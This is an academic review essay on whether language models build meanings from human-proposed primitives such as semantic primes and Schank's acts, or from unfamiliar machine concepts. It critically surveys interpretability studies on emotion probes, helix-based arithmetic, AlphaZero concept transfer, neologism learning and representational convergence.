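Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. This finding is consistent with both sides of the dispute, because the model's representation of fear could be assembled from parts or, as Fodor would have expected, have no parts. To find out, a researcher could check whether the representation can be reconstructed better from the primes in the explication of fear than from those in the explication of pride.

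### Emotions without emotion words

Keeman designed the scenes without emotion words, described in the previous section, partly to test the findings of Tak and colleagues, whose descriptions often contain such words. He first repeated their probing experiment on 80 texts from the same collection, using eight emotions. In all six models, the probes scored at least 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On his own scenes, they scored between about 0.93 and 0.99.

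He also checked whether his probe for emotional scenes was detecting vivid writing rather than emotion. He wrote neutral stories with as much sensory detail and similar sentence structure, and the probe gave them an average score of 0.04, against 0.999 for the emotional scenes. He then removed the two worked examples from the prompt, since both contained emotion words. The score for telling the eight emotions apart in the smaller instruction-trained Llama model barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.938.

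This makes it unlikely that probes for emotions depend entirely on vocabulary. Vocabulary is harder to rule out for primes, because the primes are themselves common words and a researcher would need similar scenes for each one. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) has since introduced a set of emotional scenes four times as large as Keeman's first. It could help with FEEL, but writing scenes for all 65 primes would take a lot of work. For a prime like BECAUSE or MAYBE, it is not obvious how to write two scenes that differ only in whether they convey it.

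Like the activations that Keeman copied between texts, a direction for FEEL might convey only that a scene is emotional. It could then greatly affect emotional language in general but provide little evidence about how the model separates guilt from anger.

The second prediction, that a direction stays the same across languages, has some indirect support from a study of emotions. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) describes a trained steering method for three models that pushes a text's representation towards a chosen emotion. For most emotions, in English and in other languages, the model then classified the text as the intended emotion more than 80% of the time. Nearly every combination of emotion and language reached at least 50%, and the texts kept most of their original meaning. This suggests that models handle emotions similarly across languages. But joy and anger are not primes, and NSM's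 supporters have long argued that emotion words differ subtly between languages. Stronger evidence for their theory would be that primes transfer across languages while the emotion concepts built from them do not.

### Twenty-eight scales and three dimensions

GOOD, BAD, BIG and SMALL are among the few primes that form obvious pairs of opposites. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales between opposites, and have found that the ratings largely reduce to three dimensions: how good, strong and active a thing seems. These three judgments predict much of how people rate its warmth, kindness or softness.

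Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models. They worked with embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer does anything. For each of 28 scales, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", and averaged the differences between their vectors:

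d = (1/10) Σ (a_j⁺ − a_j⁻) / ‖a_j⁺ − a_j⁻‖

Here a_j⁺ and a_j⁻ are the vectors for the two words in pair j. The study then measured how far 301 other words lay along each scale's direction and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales.

The three main dimensions in these measurements accounted for 40–55% of the variance. If the 28 scales had been unrelated, any three dimensions would have accounted for about 11%. The scales therefore overlap a great deal, but saying that they reduce to three would be an exaggeration, because roughly half of the variation lies outside those dimensions.

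The first dimension runs from bad to good in all three sizes of Gemma, which is somewhat encouraging for NSM, since GOOD and BAD are among its primes. The second dimension concerns strength in people's ratings, but in the models it runs from "blank" and "bland" to "colorful" and "savory", a contrast in vibrancy, which no linguist in this dispute has proposed as a primitive. The results also depend on the choice of scales, since a survey with many scales about moral and aesthetic quality will tend to produce a strong good–bad dimension whatever the model is like.

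These dimensions are also poor candidates for the parts of a word's meaning, because a word's scores on the three dimensions can reflect the attitudes it evokes without specifying what it refers to. "Fraud" and "thief" are both near the bad end of the survey's first dimension, but an explication has to show how their meanings differ.

The steering results bear more directly on the fourth prediction. Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's embedding along one scale and asked the model about the others. When they made "winter" more beautiful, for example, the model also became more likely to associate it with kindness. These side effects were larger when the cosine between the two scales' directions was higher. For the most closely aligned scales, they reached about 10 percentage points in the smallest model and were still substantial in the larger ones.

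So a researcher who steers a model along the GOOD direction should expect beauty, kindness and health to shift too. This would not show that GOOD is a component of all three, because people often write about good things and kind things together, and the model may have learned that association without building one concept out of the other. To support Prediction 4, the side effects would have to match the linguist's analysis more closely than they match ordinary correlation.

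A researcher could try to remove the overlap between the directions, as Tak and colleagues did with appraisals. But when Kozlowski and colleagues applied a standard transformation that makes the main axes of the embedding space independent of one another, the average correlation with people's ratings fell by about 20%. This is a reason for caution, because some of the overlap seems to be part of the meanings themselves.

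Their findings describe embeddings, which are fixed weights, and later layers may arrange the same scales differently. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) show how much the choice of layer and context can matter. They trained probes on ten models to predict human data on 58 properties of words, such as emotional tone, concreteness and the age at which people learn them. They obtained a vector for each word in three ways: from the word alone, from the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and from an average over 50 sentences containing it.

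The researchers also trained each probe on shuffled ratings and subtracted that score from the real one, to control for what a probe can learn from noise. Every property became easier to recover when the word appeared in context, by a median of 0.112 on this measure. The last layer never gave the best score. Scores for properties such as word frequency peaked in earlier layers than scores for emotional and sensory properties.

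Their selectivity measure subtracts the shuffled probes' scores, which were below zero, so it comes out higher than the share of variance explained. In one model, a selectivity of 0.75 corresponds to explaining 59% of the variance. Still, a researcher who fed a model only the word "want" and read its last layer could get a poor result for WANT even if the model represents it well elsewhere.

### Models that write explications

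Several groups have also had language models write in primes. In the study that automated the substitution test, Baartmans and colleagues trained two models, called DeepNSM, to produce explications. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write over 440,000 candidate explications for 88,078 word senses from the dictionary database WordNet. After scoring the candidates automatically, they kept about 44,000 and used nearly all of them to train versions of Llama with one and eight billion parameters.

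One part of the score measures how closely a text keeps to NSM's vocabulary:

legality = 10 × (primes − molecules) / total words

"Molecules" here means any other words apart from common grammatical ones. A 20-word explication with 12 primes and 3 molecules would score 4.5. The other part is a substitution score, which mainly reflects how much the text helps a language model guess a hidden word. On a test set of 149 words, the results were as follows:

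| Source of the description | Legality (−10 to 10) | Substitution score (at most 40) | Share containing the word itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet definitions | −4.7 | 12.14 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 2.3 | 7.86 | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 4.6 | 6.95 | 1.3% |
| DeepNSM 8B | 5.4 | 7.34 | 3.3% |

DeepNSM keeps closest to the primes and had the highest combined score, but ordinary definitions did much better on substitution, scoring 12.14 to DeepNSM's 7.34. Baartmans and colleagues call this misleading, because definitions use few primes and sometimes contain the word they define. That circularity can explain only part of the gap. Even if the circular 10% of definitions had all received the maximum score of 40, the other 90% would need to average about 9.0, which is still above DeepNSM's score. The prompted Llama model also beat DeepNSM on substitution, with fewer circular texts.

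So most of the definitions' advantage probably comes from their richer vocabulary. A definition of "cello" can mention strings and a bow, while an explication has to describe them in simpler words. NSM's supporters aim for explications that any language can express, not for the best clues, so this result doesn't refute NSM. DeepNSM's explications did well when tested on translation. After translation into Kinyarwanda and back, they scored 55.6 out of 100 for matching the original wording, compared with 35.1 for definitions. Reviewers who did not know which model wrote each explication ranked the larger DeepNSM model first 33% of the time and GPT-4o first 28%.

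None of these results show how a model stores meanings. DeepNSM was trained on examples of the target format, and a model can learn to write in a format without using it internally. The weak performance of smaller models without this training doesn't settle the question either, since a model could rely on primes internally and still be bad at writing them out, just as most people can't state the grammatical rules they follow.

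In *Faithful by Definition*, Xing and Cambria (2026) avoid the question by predicting emotions from the explication alone. A trained model turns a description of an event into an explication, a short script with twelve slots that uses only NSM's vocabulary. A fixed list of rules, taken from published definitions, then maps the script to an emotion. Because the rules use only the script, anyone can see why the system chose "guilt", for example. The system was right 33% of the time on a small test set, and Xing and Cambria report no significant difference in accuracy from an ordinary opaque model.

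Their guarantee covers only the step from script to label. The trained model that writes the script is as opaque as any other, and it may produce "someone did something bad" using features that have nothing to do with SOMEONE, DO or BAD. To learn whether DeepNSM or this parser uses primes internally, a researcher would have to examine the activations while it processes "envy", before it writes anything, and check whether they match the explication of envy better than that of some other emotion.

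### Probes for event structure

Researchers who train probes have more often studied the primitives proposed by other linguists. Much of the groundwork used BERT and related models, which process a sentence in both directions, unlike the models behind chatbots.

In *What do you learn from context?* (2019), Ian Tenney and colleagues included the scored proto-role properties in a large set of probing tasks. Their probe received a model's vectors for a verb and one of its participants, and had to predict properties such as whether the participant was aware of the event or changed state. Across the tasks, they found that reading words in context helped a great deal with grammar but much less with meaning. One plausible reason is that a probe can often predict the answer from single words, for example that a judge is aware of what happens and a book is not. Sentences such as "The judge slept through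 the verdict" would test whether the probe also uses information about the event.

Verb classes look easier for models. In 2022, David Yi and colleagues probed BERT and three similar models for the sentence patterns a verb allows. For instance, "break" can appear in both "The child broke the cup" and "The cup broke", but "cut" can't appear in "The bread cut". The probes were very accurate for most patterns, especially in the middle and upper layers. Template theorists explain the two uses of "break" with CAUSE and BECOME, so their theory passes a test it could have failed. But predicting text requires information about which sentences a verb can appear in, and a model could store that as a fact about grammar without representing causation.

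In the same year, Eleni Metheniti, Tim Van de Cruys and Nabil Hathout tested something closer to BECOME. They asked whether models distinguish events that have a natural endpoint, like building a shed, from those that don't, like running. In English and French, the models' vectors contained this information even without special training, but the models were somewhat biased by verb tense and word order. A probe for completion could easily detect the past tense instead, since people mostly use it for events that are over.

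These studies mainly address the first prediction, and they show that information about events is available in the models. The studies don't show that a model which represents CAUSE in "break" uses the same direction in "melt" and "kill", or that altering that direction would change what the model infers. Those are the second and fourth predictions, and they matter more for the claim that CAUSE is a building block.

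### Compressing events into acts

Balogh asked whether a program that searches for the shortest description of many events would produce Schank's acts without being given them. The program represents an event by the facts that hold before and after it. For example, it represents John giving Mary the book as (John, has, book) before and (Mary, has, book) after.

It starts with four generic operators. SET adds a fact, UNSET removes one, CHANGE replaces a value, and MOVE_PROP takes a property away from one entity and gives it to another. It then alternates between two phases:

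1. In the "wake" phase, it searches for a sequence of up to three operators that turns the facts before each event into the facts after it.
2. In the "sleep" phase, it looks for patterns in those sequences and proposes new operators. A new operator may be a special case of an old one, such as MOVE_PROP with "has" built in, or a combination of two that often occur together.

The program keeps a new operator if adding it shortens the total description, which includes both the list of operators and the descriptions of all the events. At the end, it removes any operators that do not shorten the total.

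To describe John's gift to Mary with the generic operator, the program has to specify five things: the operator, John, Mary, the property "has" and the book. With the special operator, which has "has" built in, it specifies only four. Balogh counts these as 5 bits and 4 bits, although they are really choices, and picking one person out of 24 takes more than one bit. Including the special operator in the list adds 5 to the total, for its three slots and two patterns, one for the fact it removes and one for the fact it adds. Each use saves 1, so five uses make up for the addition. His data contained 110 such events, so the operator saved 110 and added 5.

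The specialised operator has the same function as ATRANS. Encoding the mailing of a book takes 10 bits with the generic operators, 5 for the change of owner and 5 for the change of place, but 6 with a combined operator. The program also found counterparts of PTRANS and MTRANS and, with enough data, INGEST.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because Balogh generated the events from templates he had sorted by Schank's categories, with giving and stealing under ATRANS and walking and flying under PTRANS. He describes this stage as a check that the algorithm works, and it is a reasonable one. The more important test used two datasets made by other people. ATOMIC contains crowdworkers' statements about the causes and effects of everyday events, and GLUCOSE contains causal explanations of sentences in short stories.

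Using more careful probabilistic costs than in the example above, he compared three lists of operators by the average number of bits per event and the share of events they could describe:

| Events | Four generic operators | Schank's acts, coded by hand | Discovered operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30.9 bits, 100% | 30.1 bits, 81% | 27.6 bits, 100% |
| ATOMIC | 35.7 bits, 100% | 35.7 bits, 9.9% | 35.0 bits, 100% |
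| GLUCOSE | 33.6 bits, 100% | 38.9 bits, 31.3% | 32.2 bits, 100% |

Balogh concludes that Schank was right that events decompose into a few primitives, but missed most of the ones that matter in everyday life. The low coverage figures don't measure Schank's theory very well, however. Balogh counts the program's seven hand-coded operators as seven of Schank's eleven acts, but one of them, PTRANS_FULL, appears to be a second version of PTRANS, which would leave six. EXPEL, MOVE, GRASP, SPEAK and ATTEND are missing. Balogh is probably right that adding acts would not help with goals, emotions and attributes. But Schank didn't rely on acts alone, and he would have described somebody becoming happy as a change of state.

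The 100% figures for the discovered operators are not an achievement either, because the generic operators can express any change of facts before the program has learned anything. The program does shorten the descriptions, but on real data only slightly, by about 2% on ATOMIC and 4% on GLUCOSE. When Balogh trained it on 1,600 ATOMIC events and tested it on 400 others, the discovered operators needed 29.6 bits per event and the generic ones 29.7.

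The most common operators discovered in ATOMIC change what somebody wants (20% of uses), what somebody feels (18%) and what somebody is like (18%). These relations were already in the dataset, which records for each event what the participants want next, how they feel and how others would describe them. Balogh's conversion turns these entries into facts containing "wants", "feels" and "is", and the program then specialises CHANGE for each. The resulting operators, together with those for "needs" and "intends", which come from ATOMIC in the same way, account for about 72% of all uses. Their frequency is therefore weak evidence for NSM over Schank, even though WANT and FEEL are both NSM primes.

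Balogh anticipates the objection that his program only groups facts by their labels. He replies that it keeps a group only if the group shortens the total description. By the count in his example, though, a label has to occur only six times to be worth keeping, and "wants" occurred 405 times. If the designers of ATOMIC had used a single category for wants and intentions, the program would have discovered one operator for both.

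Balogh also reports that operators learned from one collection work almost as well on the other, needing less than one extra bit per event, and he takes this as a sign that they are universal. But the learned operators saved little over generic ones to begin with, so even this small increase removes most or all of the saving. Operators learned from GLUCOSE needed 35.7 bits on ATOMIC, the same as the generic operators. Operators learned from ATOMIC needed 33.1 bits on GLUCOSE, which keeps about a third of the available saving. The two collections also share labels such as "has", "feels" and "knows" because Balogh converted both into the same format.

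His study therefore bears on none of the four predictions, since it examines annotated events and not a model's activations. It does suggest that researchers could usefully check whether a model's activations reflect the difference between giving and telling, as its answers should. The information that John has the book should disappear or change after "John gave Mary the book", but the information that he knows the secret should stay after "John told Mary the secret". If copying the relevant activations from the first sentence into the second made the model answer that John no longer knew the secret, that would suggest it represents ATRANS separately from the verb "give".

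## The case that models use unfamiliar concepts

All the tests in the previous section started from concepts that people already had, such as appraisals, semantic primes or Schank's acts. A model could pass them all and still rely on distinctions that nobody thought to look for. Several research groups argue that this is possible or even likely, and each has its own name for such distinctions.

### Machine concepts, alien concepts and xeno-representations

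Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe machine concepts and human concepts as two overlapping sets, each containing some concepts that the other lacks. A possible example of a machine-only concept comes from AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move surprised expert players, and it may have chosen the move because of a general pattern on the board that people still haven't identified.

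In the same position paper, Hewitt and colleagues warn that many apparent matches are only approximate. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single neuron, later called the "sentiment neuron", that tracked a text's sentiment fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word for it, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. But they assume that human and machine concepts differ, so their paper isn't independent evidence for that difference.

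Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the stricter term *alien concepts* for machine concepts that people couldn't understand even with some effort and a good explanation. People may be able to learn many other machine concepts that way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. In the strong version, people can understand everything important to a system's behaviour, and in the weak version they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either version is true, only that researchers can't succeed in explaining models to people if even the weak version is false.

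In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) call an unfamiliar concept a *xeno-representation*. They stress that finding a representation is different from interpreting it. Researchers might know where it is, when it is active and what happens when they change it, and still be unable to say what it represents.

Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples. One of them, the "echoid", makes distant parts of a text more likely to share a feature of spelling. The researchers accept that people could describe this regularity completely, so it fits poorly in a list of things for which people have no adequate concept.

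### Counting the possible properties

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They treat a property of a model's internal state as a set of possible activations. The property "KNOW is present", for instance, is the set of all activations in which the model represents somebody as knowing something. Any other set of activations also counts as a property, however arbitrary.

Each property of activations corresponds to the set of activations that have it. With three possible activations there are 2³ = 8 such sets, and with N there are 2^N. If activations are lists of real numbers, there are infinitely many of them, and Cantor's theorem implies that no numbered list, even an infinite one, can include all the sets. A numbered list can include every description, because each is a finite string of symbols and we can order the strings by length, then alphabetically. So there are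 more properties than descriptions, and some properties have no description in any language, including mathematics and computer code.

The argument is valid, but it applies to almost anything. The temperature of a room is also a real number, so some sets of temperatures have no finite description, yet nobody concludes that thermostats use concepts humans can't understand. The argument also gives no reason to prefer one inventory over another. Sentences can be put in a numbered list whether they are written with 65 primes or a million, so adding primitives would leave the gap between sentences and sets just as large.

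Real models store numbers with finite precision, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. A layer with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has at most N = 2^65,536 possible states. Each of the 2^N properties of these states can in principle be described by listing the states that have it, but nearly all of the descriptions are hopelessly long. Fewer than one property in a thousand can be described in fewer than N − 10 bits.

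The properties that a trained model uses are among the exceptions. A model with eight billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits. Those weights determine any distinction that affects what the model computes next, so the weights and a note about where to look are enough to describe it. This description takes up a minute fraction of N bits. No such model could therefore use a property that has no feasible description.

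Pierucci and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether trained models use distinctions outside human concepts. Sixteen gigabytes of weights is no use as an explanation. A useful explanation would be a much shorter description that a person could follow, and counting sets can't show whether one exists.

### A new code, a new compound or a new primitive

A model's concepts could seem unfamiliar for three quite different reasons.

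The model may store a familiar concept in an unfamiliar code. Similarly, a clock dial might baffle somebody who had only seen digital clocks, even though it shows the same time.

A model may have a *new compound*, a single feature for a combination of familiar things that people have never named. People could describe the habit of reading bad news on a phone for hours before anyone coined the word "doomscrolling". Pierucci and colleagues exclude such compounds from their category of xeno-representations. Their example is a mermaid, which anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand.

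A model may instead have a *new primitive*, a distinction that no combination of familiar concepts expresses. Colour is perhaps the closest human comparison. A person blind from birth can learn that the sky is blue and that blue is closer to green than to red, and can use the word "blue" correctly, but arguably still lacks part of the concept.

Only a new primitive would refute the claim that some universal inventory is enough to build every concept. Even without one, a probe that looks for a linear direction can fail if the model uses an unfamiliar code, and the model may build a familiar concept from parts other than those a linguist proposed. A linguist's list could therefore contain everything needed to express a model's concepts and still be wrong about how the model represents them.

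The lack of a word for a concept is weak evidence that the concept is a new primitive. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch "gezelligheid", a cosy and sociable warmth, and the Korean "jeong", an affection that only develops over time. Both are hard to translate in one word. But NSM's supporters specialise in writing explications for such words, and if the explications work, the words' meanings are compounds of existing primitives. People may also already have primitives missing from the linguists' lists, since nobody has fully defined "blue" using the listed ones.

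A representation can also lie between two concepts without being a third one. Pierucci and colleagues ask what is halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. For any two activations z_A and z_B, a model has intermediate points:

z(α) = (1 − α)z_A + αz_B

If love and the theorem each have their own direction, the point halfway between them is a compound that contains both at half strength. Pierucci and colleagues agree that it isn't interesting merely that the point exists. They would want to see the model treat that region in a stable, distinct way, and nobody has reported this.

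### Adding numbers by turning dials

Arithmetic provides the clearest example of an unfamiliar code. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 problems of the form a + b, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They found that they could approximate the activation for a number a with nine ingredients. One is a itself, which places the numbers along a line. The other eight are a cosine and a sine for each of four periods T, namely 2, 5, 10 and 100:

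cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

Each pair places the numbers around a circle. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit are at the same point. On the circle with period 2, even numbers are at one point and odd numbers at the other. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

The model can add two numbers by adding their angles. On the dial with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. They add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72, and 72 degrees is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. On the dial with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 25.2 and 18, which add up to 43.2, the position of 12. The position along the line can distinguish 12 from 112.

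GPT-J seems to add two numbers in stages. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the numbers' helices to the last token. The model then combines them into a helix for the sum around layers 14 to 18 and turns that into an answer in layers 19 to 27. Copying the outputs of 20 of the model's 448 attention heads reproduced about 84% of the effect of copying them all.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the code by activation patching. They ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with a reconstruction of the right one, and measured how much the score for the right answer rose. They compared the helix with the real activation, with the nine directions along which the activations vary most, and with a polynomial that also has nine terms:

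| Task | Real activation | Nine main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder when dividing a by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix reproduces most of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the activations entirely.

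Nobody teaches children to add this way, but the concepts involved are familiar ones, such as size, evenness or last digit. Only the way the model encodes them is unfamiliar. A researcher who assumed that numbers lie along a line would have found the line and missed the dials, which contribute most to the addition. Reconstructions from the dials alone scored 6.83 on addition.

The finding is harder to reconcile with the view that models build concepts as people do. NSM includes ONE, TWO and MORE, which suggests an account of "seven" based on counting. These models instead seem to build the number from its size and several remainders. The helix also does worse than the nine main directions on three of the six tasks, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix misses, though this could turn out to be quite ordinary.

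### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

It isn't surprising when a system that learns only from people uses human concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations. An unsupervised method also found several factors that people could interpret.

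In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that chess players didn't have. They searched AlphaZero's internal representations without deciding in advance what to look for, and kept the concepts that were both new and teachable. They illustrated each concept with *prototypes*, chess positions paired with solutions.

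Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions of this kind, studied prototypes, and then took another test. All four improved. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and small in their summary of the project. The grandmasters might also have improved partly because they got used to AlphaZero's general style. Researchers could separate this effect from learning a particular concept by having other grandmasters study the same number of randomly chosen AlphaZero solutions.

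If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, these are most likely new compounds of familiar ones. Chess players already have concepts for the pieces, their moves, threats and sacrifices, and they could express a new plan as an arrangement of those. A few positions also seem more likely to teach a strong player a new combination of familiar ideas than a new basic idea. The experiment doesn't prove that the concepts are compounds, since people can sometimes learn from examples what they can't define.

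The study also can't show how common incomprehensible concepts are, because the method keeps only teachable ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what people know but is within their grasp. That is a fair conclusion about the concepts the researchers taught, but it remains open whether people could grasp the ones the method filtered out.

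### Words that only models treat as synonyms

If models have concepts without names, people could invent names for them. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding. A prompt such as "Give me a ⟨new word⟩ answer" should then produce a particular kind of answer.

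They trained one word for each of seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and answering in a single sentence, using 700 questions with three sampled answers each. On 100 other questions, they measured how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers the word closed:

share of gap = (score with the word − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

The average was 92%. The researchers also asked the model what each word meant, then replaced the word in the prompt with the model's reply. Long descriptions, which another model condensed from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average. The best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

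Some of those synonyms looked strange. In an informal experiment with a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because it changes the models' behaviour in a way people wouldn't expect from its meaning.

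"Lack" is at most an unfamiliar code for a familiar concept. People understand the behaviour, brevity, and only its link to this word is surprising. Even the link makes some sense in hindsight, since an answer that lacks most of its content is short. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so they may have picked up the association from similar training.

The main experiment suggests a more mundane source for some of the other synonyms. Each new word started out with the embedding of an ordinary word, either "accurate" or "single", before training changed it:

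| Trained behaviour | Starting word | Synonyms the model gave | Largest share of gap closed by one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific | 13% |
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 57% |
| One sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record, text | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 5% |
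| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 25% |
| Refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient, nonfunctional | 44% |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little, mini | 24% |

"Exact" and "precise" are synonyms of "accurate", and "solitary" and "lone" are synonyms of "single". These synonyms may reflect what remained of the starting word rather than how the model represents brevity or the overuse of "like". This doesn't explain every row, and "exact" does shorten answers. Training each word again from several starting points would show which synonyms still appear.

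Another of their experiments offers a better candidate for a machine concept. They taught Gemma a new word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People can state this rule, but they can't easily tell by reading which answers satisfy it. With the new word in the prompt, 66.7% of Gemma's answers satisfied the rule, compared with 28.1% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Gemma could therefore learn something that is hard to pick up from a few examples. But an answer's probability depends on many things, such as its length, phrasing and choice of facts, so this concept too could be a complicated compound.

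### Why researchers might expect familiar concepts

None of this evidence includes a clear case of a new primitive. Pierucci and colleagues compare this lack of examples to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of extraterrestrial life in such a large universe. They answer that researchers usually look for concepts people already have, and judge even unsupervised methods by whether people can label the results. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of examples as strong evidence against new primitives, but there are also reasons to think new primitives might be rare.

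Language models learn mostly from human writing, which uses human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that models' concepts should therefore overlap largely with human ones. They add that training may also produce intermediate steps that help with prediction but match no human concept.

Text contains patterns that its writers don't have in mind. In the 1960s, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace worked out who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers partly from how often each candidate used words such as "upon". Readers don't need a concept for that difference to understand the essays, but a model could use it to predict the next word. Patterns of this kind show that a model can go beyond what people notice, but they don't show that it needs a new primitive, because they still combine familiar concepts, here a word and a frequency.

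New primitives may be more likely in models that learn from sensors people don't have. Pierucci and colleagues mention electronic noses, which detect chemicals with an array of gas sensors. A distinction in the sensors' signals might not match any smell a person could recognise.

**Convergence between models.** In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, even if one learns from text and another from images. If so, that representation might reflect the structure of the world, and people might share it, since they live in the same world.

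Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making a network wider or deeper can raise its similarity score with another network even if the two are no more alike. To correct for this, they shuffle the pairs, so that one model's activation for a picture of a dog is no longer matched with the other's activation for a sentence about a dog. Any similarity that remains must be due to chance, so they count only a score well above the shuffled ones as agreement.

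After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, but the overlap in nearest neighbours remained. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of "dog" are "wolf", "fox" and "cat" in one model and "wolf", "cat" and "horse" in another. The models share two neighbours out of three, even if the distances to "dog" are quite different. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on these local relationships.

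Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain the dispute by ranking measures of agreement from weak to strong. The Platonic hypothesis is that models agree in the strongest sense, but the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, which is close to the weakest measure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical criticism that larger models have more chances to match by accident, so similarity alone doesn't establish that they represent the same thing.

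Agreement about which words are neighbours doesn't show that models share primitives. Two models could both place "dog" near "wolf" without having any basic dimension in common, just as two maps of a city can agree about which shops are next to each other even if one is stretched and the other is upside down. Pierucci and colleagues also point out that models could agree with one another on a distinction that people don't have. Convergence would then make the concept easier to find, but it would still be unfamiliar to us.

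**A theory that predicts human concepts.** Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to derive a link between activations and human concepts. They suppose that hidden concepts z_1, …, z_ℓ, such as tense or topic, generate both a context x and the next token. Under certain conditions, a model that predicts the next token well has activations of roughly this form:

f(x) ≈ A[log p(z_1 | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

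Here f(x) is the activation, A is a matrix and b is a fixed list of numbers. The brackets contain the logarithm of the probability of each possible value of each concept, given the context. If a context is 99% likely to be in the past tense and 1% likely to be in the present, the entries for tense are about −0.01 and −4.6. To recover the concepts, the researchers try to undo the mixing by A with a network similar to an SAE.

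Liu and colleagues define the hidden concepts as human-interpretable from the start, so their result doesn't show that a model's concepts will be human ones. The mathematics doesn't depend on that part of the definition. If concepts that people couldn't understand had generated the text, the same formula would follow, and the method would recover those concepts.

The conditions are also demanding. The context must leave almost no doubt about any of the concepts, and an ambiguous sentence does not do this. The probability of each concept must change very little with the choice of next token. Liu and colleagues find this plausible because each token involves only a few concepts. This seems less plausible for a concept like WANT, which is far more likely if the next token is "wanted" than if it is "river".

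In experiments, their method matched human concepts somewhat better than SAEs did. For 27 contrasts, each changing one concept, they compared each method's features with estimates from labelled examples. The correlations were about 0.70–0.80 for the better versions of their method and 0.60–0.70 for SAEs. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, their method often scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. Both tests use concepts that people had already labelled, so they couldn't have revealed an unfamiliar one.

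### What would count as finding a new primitive

Pierucci and colleagues propose three signs of a xeno-representation: researchers can find it repeatedly across different texts, changing it affects what the model does, and attempts to interpret it give weak or inconsistent results. The first two are good requirements for any feature. The third is a problem because failing to explain something isn't evidence that it has no explanation. Different labelling methods will also disagree about a direction that mixes two unrelated but ordinary features.

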